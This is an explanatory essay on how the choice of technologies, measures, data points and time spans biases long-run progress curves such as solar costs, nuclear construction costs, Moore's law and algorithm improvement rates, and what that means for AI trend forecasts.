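# Selection Bias in Long-Run Curves of Technological Progress and in AI Trend Forecasts

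## What a progress curve shows and where selection enters

A progress curve plots a technology's cost or performance against time. Engineers and economists use these curves to summarise how fast a technology has improved, and forecasters extend them to estimate where it will stand in ten or twenty years. The most famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now draw similar curves for artificial intelligence (AI), and many forecasts of AI capabilities are based on them. The slope of any progress curve depends partly on which technologies, measures, data points and years its makers chose.

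Three energy price histories illustrate how large the effect can be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, plotted coal, nuclear power and solar modules on one chart. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330.

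Someone who had seen only the coal series might conclude that energy prices fluctuate and that nobody should expect progress. The nuclear series alone would suggest that complicated energy technologies become more expensive as an industry matures, and the solar series alone would suggest that prices normally fall steeply and keep falling. The three series also track the prices of different things: a fuel, the electricity leaving a plant, and one component of a solar installation, whose other parts have not fallen in price as fast. Farmer and Lafond call their alignment of the two price axes "purely suggestive". They wanted to show that technologies improve at very different rates, and of the three, only solar is among the 53 improving technologies on which they then test forecasts.

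### Growth rates and doubling times

On an ordinary chart, the solar line is within about 1% of the bottom by the time the price has dropped from $1,910 to $20, so the later fall from $20 to $0.82 is too small to see. A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal ratios equal heights, so a fall from $100 to $10 takes up as much room as a fall from $10 to $1.

Such a scale suits exponential change, in which a quantity grows or shrinks by the same proportion every year:

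p(t) = p0·exp(μt)

Here p0 is the starting value, t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of change. Improvement means a negative μ for a cost and a positive μ for performance or computing power. Taking logarithms gives ln p(t) = ln p0 + μt, which is a straight line with slope μ. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means a constant percentage change each year, and a bend means the rate has changed.

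Writers report the same rate μ as an annual growth factor, g = exp(μ), or as a doubling time in years, ln 2 / μ, which equals ln 2 / ln g. A quantity that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles every ln 2 / ln 4.5 = 0.693 / 1.504 = 0.461 years, or about 5.5 months. The annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months, so a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 2^(12/5.5), or about 4.5.

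| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 24 months | 5.7-fold |
| 1.59 | 18 months | 10-fold |
| 2 | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 4 | 6 months | 1,024-fold |
| 4.5 | 5.5 months | about 1,850-fold |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold |

Growth of 4.5-fold is an increase of 350%, not 450%. The table also shows why modest biases matter. Shortening a doubling time from 6 months to 5.5 raises the five-year projection by about 80%. For a falling quantity, the same formula with the minus sign dropped gives a halving time.

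### Four choices

Selection bias is error that arises when the observed cases or data points differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. Survivorship bias is selection bias caused by recording what succeeded or lasted and omitting what failed or stalled. For example, a table of ten-year returns for today's investment funds has this bias because funds that did badly tended to close and drop off the list.

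Selection enters a progress curve through the choice of technologies, measure, data points, period and curve shape. A dispute about nuclear construction costs involved all of these choices. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built, and concluded that rising cost is not inherent to the technology. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused them of cherry-picking.

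Selection can enter a progress curve through the choice of cases, just as people who believe that household appliances used to last longer are often looking at the old ones that still work. The cases in a progress curve are usually technologies, but a single name such as "nuclear power" can cover many different histories. Lovering and colleagues noted that earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, mostly in the United States and France. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of the paper's authors worked, published a summary under the same title that called the United States an outlier and reported a continuous decline in costs in South Korea. Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, that its figures were unaudited and came from the national utility,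 and that pooling countries hides each country's own trend.

Later evidence partly supports both positions. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. A second country without escalation makes it harder to attribute rising costs to the technology alone, and it fits the view of Koomey and colleagues that no single worldwide curve for nuclear costs means very much.

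The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of cases. Lovering and colleagues used the overnight cost of nuclear plants, which excludes interest during construction. Koomey and colleagues objected that reactors take years to build, sometimes more than a decade, so financing is a large part of what owners pay. Even within the United States, the size of the increase depends on the measure. The cost of nuclear electricity rose two- to threefold in Farmer and Lafond's chart, while construction cost per watt rose roughly tenfold in the data of Liu and colleagues, although the two series also cover somewhat different years.

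The flat line for coal in Farmer and Lafond's chart describes the fuel correctly, but it doesn't show how the technology for burning it changed. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found no trend in the American mine price of coal from 1882 to 2006, but the cost of electricity made from that coal fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. Improvements in how efficiently plants converted fuel into electricity account for 55% of the fall, and fuller use of the plants accounts for another 26%. After 1970 the cost rose again, mainly because plants became more expensive to build.

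Selection also enters through the choice of data points. A record series keeps only the best result achieved up to each date, so it can never show a decline, just as a runner's list of personal bests never shows her getting slower. Including or excluding early or unusual cases can also change a curve's slope. Lovering and colleagues included American demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, whose high and falling costs make the long-run American trend look better. Koomey and colleagues considered these plants nearly irrelevant because they produced tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most, whereas the reactors that utilities built after 1970 produced around 1,000.

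Finally, the analyst chooses where the curve starts and ends and what line to fit to it. If a thirteen-year-old is 1.56 metres tall and growing 8 centimetres a year, a straight line gives a height of almost three metres at age thirty. In the nuclear dispute, the complaint concerned solar power, which Lovering and colleagues had plotted for comparison using a source that covered only 2000 to 2012 and so left out large price falls before and after that period.

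The solar series is sensitive to its starting date in other ways. The 1956 and 2013 prices alone imply that module prices halved about every 5.1 years. Farmer and Lafond's estimate from 1980 onwards, a μ of −0.10, gives a halving time of 6.9 years. The faster rate depends on the single price from 1956, before solar cells had their first practical use, on a satellite in 1958. A widely used public version of the curve, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), joins three sources end to end and begins in 1975, so it misses the earliest fall.

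Recent solar data also bear on the shape of the curve. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), puts the lifetime cost of electricity from new solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour. The trade outlet TaiyangNews, in its summary of the report, *IRENA: Renewables Save $480 Billion in Fossil Fuel Costs In 2025*, noted that this cost had fallen by 89% since 2010 and had not changed in 2025. One flat year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but the agency expects slower declines up to 2035. A forecaster who fits one straight line to the whole period assumes that the rate of decline stays constant.

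### Measurement error, and the question asked

Selection is a different problem from measurement error, in which the right case is in the dataset but its recorded value is wrong. Liu and colleagues had the latter problem with Flamanville 3, a French reactor still under construction when they collected their data. Published estimates ranged from about $4 to $8.62 per watt. They plotted the lowest and meant to mark it as "more than $4", but the printed figure left out the "more than" sign by mistake. A French government audit later put the cost above $10. Koomey and colleagues alleged a similar fault in the French accounts that Lovering and colleagues had used, saying they omitted €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs.

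Correcting every number in a dataset would remove measurement error but leave selection bias unchanged. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reduce selection bias either. The runner could learn nothing about her ordinary days from a thousand more personal bests. The two problems often occur together. In a talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu said that independently audited reactor costs are basically impossible to get anywhere, which leaves researchers with news stories, industry reports and regulatory filings. They can plot only the reactors with published costs, and those figures may be wrong.

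Whether a selected sample misleads depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether any AI system can yet find a serious flaw in banking software needs the best result so far, and an average over all systems would be dangerously reassuring. A hospital deciding what to expect from the software it can afford needs the typical result, and the best one is too optimistic. The nuclear dispute seems easier to resolve once the questions are separated. If the question is whether reactor costs must always rise, a few well-documented countries where they did not are enough to settle it, and searching for such countries is legitimate. South Korean costs from decades ago are only loosely relevant to an American utility estimating the cost of its next reactor.

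AI forecasters rely on three curves because AI has no single measure comparable to dollars per watt. The first tracks training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies can buy compute and plan for it years ahead, so it is relatively easy to project. The second tracks algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The third tracks capability, such as a system's test scores or the length of the tasks it completes. Forecasters need this curve because they can't tell from the amount of compute alone which jobs a model can handle.

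Many forecasts multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, then use past capability results to estimate what abilities the product implies. Errors in the growth rates multiply too. Suppose, for illustration, that compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Together they would grow twelvefold a year, or 1,728-fold in three years. If a favorable selection of algorithms made efficiency appear to grow fourfold a year instead, the three-year figure would be 4,096-fold.

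## Choosing which technologies to include

Estimates of how fast a typical technology improves range from under 3% a year to almost 20%. The estimates differ partly because the researchers included different technologies. Some picked well-known examples, some used whatever data they could find, and a few worked through a list that covered a whole field.

### Famous technologies

Discussions of technological progress often begin with Moore's law. People cite its long run as evidence that progress is fast, or its recent difficulties as evidence that progress has slowed. Both arguments rely on an indicator that became well known because it had risen so quickly. Few people know how the cost of laying sewer pipe has changed since 1970, but more probably would if it had halved every two years.

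Someone who treats a famous indicator as typical will overestimate how fast technology in general improves. Someone who compares the indicator's recent rate with its earlier rate is likely to make a different mistake and find a slowdown, even if technology as a whole is improving as fast as ever. The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary values to follow extreme ones. Suppose that technologies improve at an average rate m in two successive periods, with the same spread of rates in both. If a technology improved at rate r1 in the first period, the best straight-line guess for its rate r2 in the second is

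E[r2 | r1] = m + ρ(r1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between technologies' rates in the two periods. If the average rate is 5%, ρ is 0.6 and a famous technology has been improving by 40% a year, its expected rate in the next period is 5 + 0.6 × 35 = 26%. An analyst who follows only that technology would see progress slow sharply, although the average hasn't changed.

The size of the effect depends on ρ. If every technology kept its own constant rate, ρ would be 1 and there would be no regression. Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts when they used longer histories, which suggests that rates are fairly persistent, although they tested only technologies with a clear record of improvement. A technology that is famous for past success can also succeed again. Vaccines, for example, were among medicine's best-known successes long before researchers developed several for COVID-19 within a year.

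In *Moore's Curse*, a column for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, warned against generalising from computer chips to other technologies. If the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 months, it grows by 59% a year. Smil gives the equivalent continuous rate μ, which is 46%. He calculated that gains in energy, materials and transport are mostly between 1.5% and 3% a year. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. Indoor lighting became 2.6% more efficient a year between 1881 and 2014, and the fuel economy of new American cars improved by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014. The energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.

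These figures are good evidence that Moore's law is a poor guide to farming or steelmaking. They are weaker evidence that 1.5% to 3% is the normal rate elsewhere, because Smil also selected his examples. He chose processes that modern life depends on, and most were already mature industries when his periods began. He counted solar cells and light-emitting diodes as part of the electronics revolution, so two of the fastest-improving energy technologies are missing from his comparison. Other materials have also improved much faster than steel. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of polyester fibre fell by about 11% a year and that of polypropylene by about 10%, though each series covers little more than a decade.

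### Technologies with available data

A large collection of cases depends less on one author's taste. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database contains cost and production histories for many products. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used 62 technologies from it to compare formulas for predicting costs. They included chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and a few others, such as beer.

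Nagy and colleagues' inclusion rule required each data series to use the same functional unit throughout and to give both production and cost (or price) for at least ten years without a gap. They included every series they could find that met these requirements, and said explicitly that they had chosen the technologies based on data availability.

These requirements favour successful products, even though they sound neutral. A product can have ten years of production figures only if someone made it for ten years and someone thought the figures worth publishing. The database shows signs of this bias. Nagy and colleagues noted that annual production of its technologies rarely fell significantly. Cumulative production, the total ever made, grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

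Because the database has few declining products, the study's main result provides little evidence about whether Wright's law or the generalised version of Moore's law is right. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If cumulative production grows as exp(gt) and cost falls as cumulative production to the power −w, then cost falls as exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −wg. The two laws therefore make the same predictions as long as production keeps growing exponentially. Nagy and colleagues found that they forecast almost equally well, with Wright's slightly more accurate. A product whose sales had collapsed would be a much better test, because its cost would almost stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's.

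Nagy and colleagues hoped that including many independent datasets would make any biases random rather than systematic. This should work for unrelated errors, such as one source overstating the price of beer and another understating the price of aluminium, but not for bias from a requirement that all 62 series had to meet. Analysts can sometimes correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of cases, but they can't do this for a kind that is missing altogether.

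### Keeping only the technologies that improved

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same database and added a few other series. When two series covered the same technology, they kept one based on data quality and length, which left 66 series. They said they had collected the data mainly based on availability, and described the result as "motley".

Chemicals make up 43 of the 66 series, largely because the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, published many chemical price histories in a 1972 book. The typical technology in the sample is therefore an industrial chemical in the decades after the Second World War. Those series end just before the oil crisis of 1973, which raised the cost of raw materials for many of these chemicals.

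Farmer and Lafond then removed every technology without a statistically significant record of improvement. For each series they calculated the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. They applied a one-sided t-test, which compares the average change with the amount of noise:

t = μ / (K / √n)

Here μ is the average yearly change, K is the standard deviation of the changes, and n is the number of changes. A technology stayed in the sample if a result at least as favourable as the one observed would occur less than 10% of the time when the true average change was zero. For most of these series, μ has to be at least about 1.3 or 1.4 standard errors below zero. Of the 66 technologies, 53 passed and 13 failed.

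Crude oil and nuclear electricity were among the 13, and they were the only two whose average cost had risen. The test also removed technologies that seemed to be improving but had noisy prices. The costs of American milk and corn both fell by about 2% a year, but only milk stayed in the sample. Milk had 79 years of data and its yearly changes had a standard deviation of only 0.02, so its average change was roughly nine standard errors below zero. Corn had 34 years of data and a standard deviation of 0.17, so its average change was less than one standard error below zero. Brazilian ethanol failed the test even though its cost was falling by about 5% a year, while carbon black, a pigment and rubber additive, passed with a cost that was falling by about 1% a year.

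The filter modestly changes the typical rate. In Farmer and Lafond's table, the median μ is about −0.06 for all 66 technologies and −0.07 for the 53 that passed, which correspond to halving times of 11.6 and 9.9 years. The mean changes a little more, from about −0.09 to −0.11.

The test has a much larger effect on some parts of the sample. Of the ten energy series, geothermal electricity, concentrating solar power, photovoltaics and wind turbines passed, while petrol, crude oil, gas pipelines, gas-fired power plants, nuclear electricity and Brazilian ethanol failed. Someone who looked only at the four that passed would conclude that energy costs always fall, and would have no example of an energy technology that became more expensive.

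Farmer and Lafond said they applied the filter because they were interested in technologies that are improving. This is reasonable for their main application, a forecast for solar modules, because solar's long record of improvement was already clear in 2013. It would be much less reasonable for a new technology when it isn't yet clear whether its costs will fall.

Farmer and Lafond evaluated their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. But they chose the 53 technologies by testing each complete series, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict. If a product's cost fell for ten years and then climbed back, the product would probably fail the test, and the results would leave out the inaccurate forecast made at year ten. The hindcasts therefore probably make forecasting look somewhat easier than it was, although the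 published results don't show by how much.

Farmer and Lafond repeatedly drew 26 of the 53 technologies at random and measured the forecast errors again. Over 10,000 trials, the errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies, but not about the effect of the filter, because all the samples came from technologies that had passed it. Repeating the hindcasts with all 66 technologies would have been more informative.

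### Algorithms from textbooks

A sampling frame is a list from which researchers draw their cases, such as all the patent classes in a country or all the algorithms in a set of textbooks. A good frame includes disappointing cases as well as successful ones. In research on algorithms, a single example shaped opinion for years before anyone tried to survey the field.

In its 2010 report *Designing a Digital Future*, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. In the council's example, as quoted on the technology site Slashdot, a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, an improvement by a factor of about 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor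 of about 43,000.

The problem was in linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear formulas. Slides from Gurobi Optimization (2017), a company that sells software for such problems, list a model with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables and give a nearly identical speed-up of 43,500. The council also cited a factor of about 30,000 for mixed-integer programming, a closely related method in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Its numerical evidence therefore came from one narrow area of computing, with the most striking number based on a single model.

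Progress in that area later became much slower. The earlier factor of 43,000 over 15 years means the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found an average algorithmic gain of about ninefold for linear programming over roughly two decades, or about 12% a year. Hardware became about 20 times faster over the same period, so it contributed more than the algorithms did. For mixed-integer programming, the algorithms improved about 50-fold and still contributed more than hardware. According to the slides from Gurobi Optimization, linear programming had made little progress since 2004. The slowdown looks like regression to the mean, but some of the difference arises because Koch and colleagues averaged over many problems, whereas the council had quoted a single impressive one.

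Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that nobody knew whether linear programming was representative. To cover the field more systematically, they examined the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and identified 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. They chose one widely used textbook for each subfield in each decade since the 1960s. This gave them 57 books, because some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades.

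Sherry and Thompson used the books' chapters and indexes to list families of algorithms that solve the same problem. Sorting a list by comparing its items is one family, with 18 algorithms. They required at least one research paper on each problem, to exclude puzzles that exist only for teaching. This left 113 families, and they used more than 1,137 papers to trace the families' histories. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the order of growth of the number of steps in the worst case. For example, an algorithm whose number of steps grows in proportion to n, the size of the problem, improves on one where it grows in proportion to n².

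They calculated a family's yearly improvement from the first algorithm's number of steps, the latest algorithm's number of steps, and the t years in between:

yearly improvement = (first steps / latest steps)^(1/t) − 1

The gain from better algorithms depends on the problem size, n. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, better algorithms reduce computation by a factor of 15 when there are 100 items and about 4 million when there are 100 million. Sherry and Thompson therefore reported results for three problem sizes. They left out three of the 113 algorithm families because the early and late algorithms were too different to compare.

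| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement rates varied enormously around these medians. Just under half of the families had little or no improvement, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In that 14%, the first algorithm typically needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with problem size, and a later one avoided this. Because of this variation, an analyst who picked only four or five families could obtain almost any average.

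The council's claim is partly right. Algorithms have improved faster than hardware in a substantial minority of families, so "in many areas" is fair, and for 14% of families the difference is enormous. But for problem sizes below about a trillion, the median family improved more slowly than hardware, so the 43,000-fold figure is a very poor guide to how algorithms usually develop.

Sherry and Thompson used textbooks from every decade, which protects against one kind of survivorship bias. A problem that seemed important in 1970 and later went out of fashion can still enter the sample through an older textbook. The protection is incomplete because they chose the subfields from modern courses, which left out any subfield that had disappeared by 2018.

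Textbooks also leave out whole kinds of progress. Authors usually include a problem only once it has a recognised solution, and new problems take years to reach a textbook. Methods that companies keep secret may never appear. Sherry and Thompson exclude algorithms that give approximate answers, as well as improvements that use less memory or spread the work over several processors. They also exclude faster code that leaves the order of growth unchanged, which is one way that commercial solvers improve. Their survey omits neural network training because it is not guaranteed to find the best answer, and researchers have had to measure its efficiency in other ways.

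### Technologies from patents

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used a much larger frame, the US patent system. They started with about 5.1 million patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015. At the time, the patent office classified each patent under both an American system and an international one. The researchers paired every American class with every international class and grouped the patents that belonged to both. One group, for instance, contains patents on internal combustion engines. They then removed groups with no more patents than chance would produce, assigned each remaining patent to the largest group it belonged to, and dropped groups with fewer than 100 patents. This left 1,757 technology domains containing 97% of the patents.

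Patents do not record how quickly a product improved, so Singh and colleagues had to estimate it. They used a patent's centrality, which measures how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They adjusted it for the patent's age, field and number of citations. Domains with more central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they borrow more from advances elsewhere. In earlier work on 30 technologies with measured rates, the correlation between average centrality and the logarithm of the yearly rate was about 0.8. Singh and colleagues fitted a line to the same 30 technologies and applied it to all 1,757 domains. The equation has the form

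K = exp(aX + b) · exp(σ²/2)

where K is the estimated yearly rate, X is the average centrality of the domain's patents, and a and b come from the fitted line. The last factor corrects for converting a prediction of the logarithm back into an ordinary rate.

The average estimate was 19% a year, but more than 60% of domains were below 12.5%, and about 83% were below 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, exceeded the researchers' figure of 36.5% for integrated circuits. The slowest was mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9%, and candles were only slightly faster. The fastest was software for managing computer networks, at 229%, and software was central to all of the top 20. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* later described a version in which the highest estimate was 216%, for a different software domain.

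The patent list determines which technologies to estimate, but the 30 measured cases used to make those estimates still came from the kind of search that Nagy and colleagues had made. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, explain that researchers looked for long performance series from credible sources and used as many as they could find. They estimated each rate using only the data points that had set new records. Together the 30 domains cover less than 15% of US patents.

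Christopher Magee told MIT News that when he began collecting rates in 2003, he noticed many things that were improving more slowly than Moore's law and tried to measure them. The 30 technologies therefore include electric motors, milling machines and hybrid corn. Even so, 12 of the 30 (40%) improve by more than 25% a year, compared with 17% of the 1,757 domains. The median measured rate for the 30 is about 15% a year.

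The fitted line can still be correct if fast technologies are overrepresented in the training data only because technologies with central patents are. But if, among technologies with equally central patents, those that improved faster were more likely to have a long published record, the 30 in the training data would lie above the true line on average, and the model would overestimate the other domains too. This seems plausible to me, but testing it would require data on technologies that nobody has measured.

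The estimates for software raise a more definite concern. None of the 30 training technologies is software, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured its long-run performance. The highest measured rate among the 30 is 65% a year, for optical telecommunications, but 11 of the 50 largest domains have estimates above that. The closest training case is probably electronic computation, measured in calculations per second, which also has the most central patents of the 30. An earlier version of the model estimated its rate at 102% a year, according to the figures in Triulzi and Magee, but the measured rate was 33%. The same version underestimated optical telecommunications, so the overestimate for computation doesn't prove that the software estimates are too high. It does make exact figures, such as 229% a year for network management, hard to trust, though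 the finding that software improves faster than candles is much safer.

The model also can't estimate that a technology has stood still or become worse, because an exponential is always positive. Even a domain with a history like that of nuclear electricity would receive a positive rate. The results include no declining technologies because the method assumes there are none, much as Farmer and Lafond's filter left them out.

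Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, asked whether 28 of these technologies were a biased selection, but said they could not fully answer the question. As a partial test, they split the 28 into random halves ten times and recalculated the correlations between patent measures and improvement rates. Their best measure, the average number of citations a patent receives in its first three years, had a correlation of 0.76 in the full sample and varied little between the halves. Like the random draws from the 53 technologies, this test can detect whether a result depends on a few unusual technologies, but not whether a problem affects the whole sample.

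Patents also leave out some advances. Benson and Magee point out that inventors can't patent some discoveries, such as the equations of electromagnetism, and that companies sometimes prefer secrecy. The 100-patent minimum removed more than 11,000 small groups, which held only about 2% of the patents. Singh and colleagues accept that some of these groups may be important emerging technologies. Those may be the most important omissions for someone forecasting new technologies.

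### How much the choice of cases explains

The typical rates in these samples differ by a factor of about ten.

| Sample | How technologies entered | Typical improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, materials and transport | One author's choice | Mostly 1.5–3% |
| 66 cost series | Available data | Median about 6% |
| 53 cost series | Available data and significant improvement | Median about 7% |
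| 30 performance series | Long, credible records | Median about 15% |
| 110 algorithm families, problems of size 1 million | Discussion in textbooks | Median 15% |
| 1,757 patent domains | Patent classes | Mean 19%, most below 12.5% |

Some of this variation comes from differences in what the samples measure, rather than from the choice of technologies. The first row mixes crop yields with efficiencies and speeds, the cost series track dollars per unit, and the algorithm survey counts computational steps. Even the same technology can have very different rates in two of the samples. The cost of hard-disk storage fell at a continuous rate of 58% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, while Triulzi and Magee report that the amount of data magnetic disks could hold per cubic centimetre rose at 32% a year.

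## Choosing the measure of progress

Both rates for magnetic disks are valid. Someone paying for a data centre cares about the cost of storing a bit, while someone designing a thin laptop also cares about how much space the bit takes up. Most technologies have several such measures, which often improve at very different rates. The history of computer chips can look like steady exponential growth, a plateau or a sudden jump, depending on the measure.

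### Computer chips since 1971

Intel released the first microprocessor, a processor on a single chip, in 1971. The Intel 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, ran at 740 kilohertz and carried out 92,000 instructions a second (González, 2018, *Trends in Processor Architecture*). By 2020 the largest chips had 54 billion transistors (Jani, 2021, *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*). That is a 23-million-fold increase, or a doubling every two years.

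Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, kept up with this for a while. Personal computers went from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. Clock speeds then levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz. If the earlier trend had continued, a computer bought in 2020 would have run at about 1,000 gigahertz. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the stall mainly to power. Faster cycles use more electricity, and the chip has to get rid of the resulting heat.

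Single-processor performance measures how quickly one processor completes a standard program. It rose by about 50% a year from 1986 to around 2002, and later by only a few percent a year. Rupp (2018), in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, attributes the part of the later gains that didn't come from the chips mainly to better compilers. These programs translate code into machine instructions, and they had improved at arranging for several operations to run at once.

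The price of a transistor kept falling, at a continuous rate of 50% a year over the 38 years of Farmer and Lafond's data. For recent years, the best evidence on the cost of computation comes from graphics processors, the chips that companies now use to train AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a doubling time of 2.25 years for the computation a dollar buys on Nvidia's best datacentre chips.

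| Measure | Until the early 2000s | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the largest chips | Doubled about every 2 years | Doubled about every 2 years |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every 2.2 years | Less than doubled in total |
| Single-processor performance | Doubled about every 1.7 years | Rose by a few percent a year |
| Cost | Transistor price halved about every 1.4 years | Computation per dollar doubled about every 2.25 years |

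Even the transistor curve depends on which chips are included. By 2018, Intel's microprocessors had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as they would have had if the count had doubled every two years. Nvidia's chips stayed closer to the trend partly because they became larger, and since 2024 the company has joined several pieces of silicon into one processor. Progress therefore looks closer to Moore's law when measured in transistors per product than in transistors per square millimetre.

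Nvidia's chips also show how much progress can vary within a single product line. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured the company's datacentre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, treating arithmetic on 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers separately. Numbers with more bits are more precise, which matters for scientific simulations, but AI training usually works with fewer.

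| Nvidia datacentre chips | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.43 years | about 130-fold |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.67 years | about 63-fold |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.05–3.79 years | 6- to 29-fold |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29–3.41 years | about 8-fold |
| Price at release | 5.03 years | about 4-fold |
| Power consumption | 15 years | about 1.6-fold |

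An AI company and a weather service could buy the same chips for ten years and reasonably disagree about how much they had improved.

The 16-bit series also shows a jump in peak performance in 2017, when Nvidia introduced circuits called tensor cores. A standard core completes one multiply-and-add step per clock cycle, whereas each of the first tensor cores completed 64, all on 16-bit numbers. The 64-bit series has no matching jump because tensor cores could not handle 64-bit numbers until later.

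### Why people quote the measure that kept rising

Computer makers in the 1990s advertised clock speed. When clock speed stopped rising, they advertised the number of processors on each chip instead. Both figures were accurate, but someone who tracked whichever one was advertised would have seen thirty years of uninterrupted growth.

Writers who want to illustrate rapid progress have a similar incentive. Rupp's chart *48 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (2020) plots five measures: transistors, single-processor performance, clock speed, power and number of processor cores. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) uses Rupp's collection but shows only transistors. This makes sense on a page about Moore's law, which concerns transistors, but readers who take the chart as a history of computer speed would miss that gains in speed slowed.

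The size of the resulting bias depends on how many measures there are and how much they vary. Suppose that five measures of a technology have independent growth rates, drawn from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected rate of the fastest is

E[fastest of five] ≈ m + 1.16s

If the measures' growth rates average 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the fastest measure grows by about 22% a year. A writer who always picks it would report more than double the typical rate without making a factual error. Real measures are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller.

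An analyst can also switch measures within one curve. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes the rapid growth in the peak performance of the company's chips. A chip can do more operations per second on smaller numbers without processing more bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Huang's law combines results for 16-bit numbers with later results for formats as small as 4 bits. They estimate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they consider it implausible that formats will keep shrinking. An AI developer whose models work equally well with the smaller formats still benefits from them, so for that developer some of the extra growth is real.

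Forecasts can hide a stall too. In Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, the chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* runs from 1976 to 2016. Its points from 2001 onwards come from an industry roadmap published in 2002, so nearly all of them are predictions. Another chart in the book, *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle*, divides the price of a transistor by clock speed and uses the same roadmap. Any error in the predicted clock speeds affects both charts, although they look like separate evidence.

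### Units that keep their meaning

A progress curve is easiest to interpret when its unit means the same thing in every year. Farmer and Lafond call this an invariant unit and say that finding one is difficult throughout technological forecasting.

Price per set is a poor measure of progress in televisions. In the data, the price of a black-and-white set fell by about 7% a year, but the sets changed over the course of the series. Price per set ignores picture quality, so it understates progress if the picture improved. If quality rose at a continuous rate of 5% a year, for example, the price of a given quality of television fell by about 12% a year.

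Economists often estimate such adjustments with a hedonic regression, which relates the prices of many models to their features:

ln p = d(t) + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + error

Here p is a model's price, x1 and x2 are features such as screen size and resolution, and b1 and b2 are the estimated effects of those features on the logarithm of price. The term d(t) captures how prices change from year to year when the features stay the same. The analyst must still choose which features to include. A regression that includes screen size but not reliability would miss the benefit of a set that rarely needs repairs.

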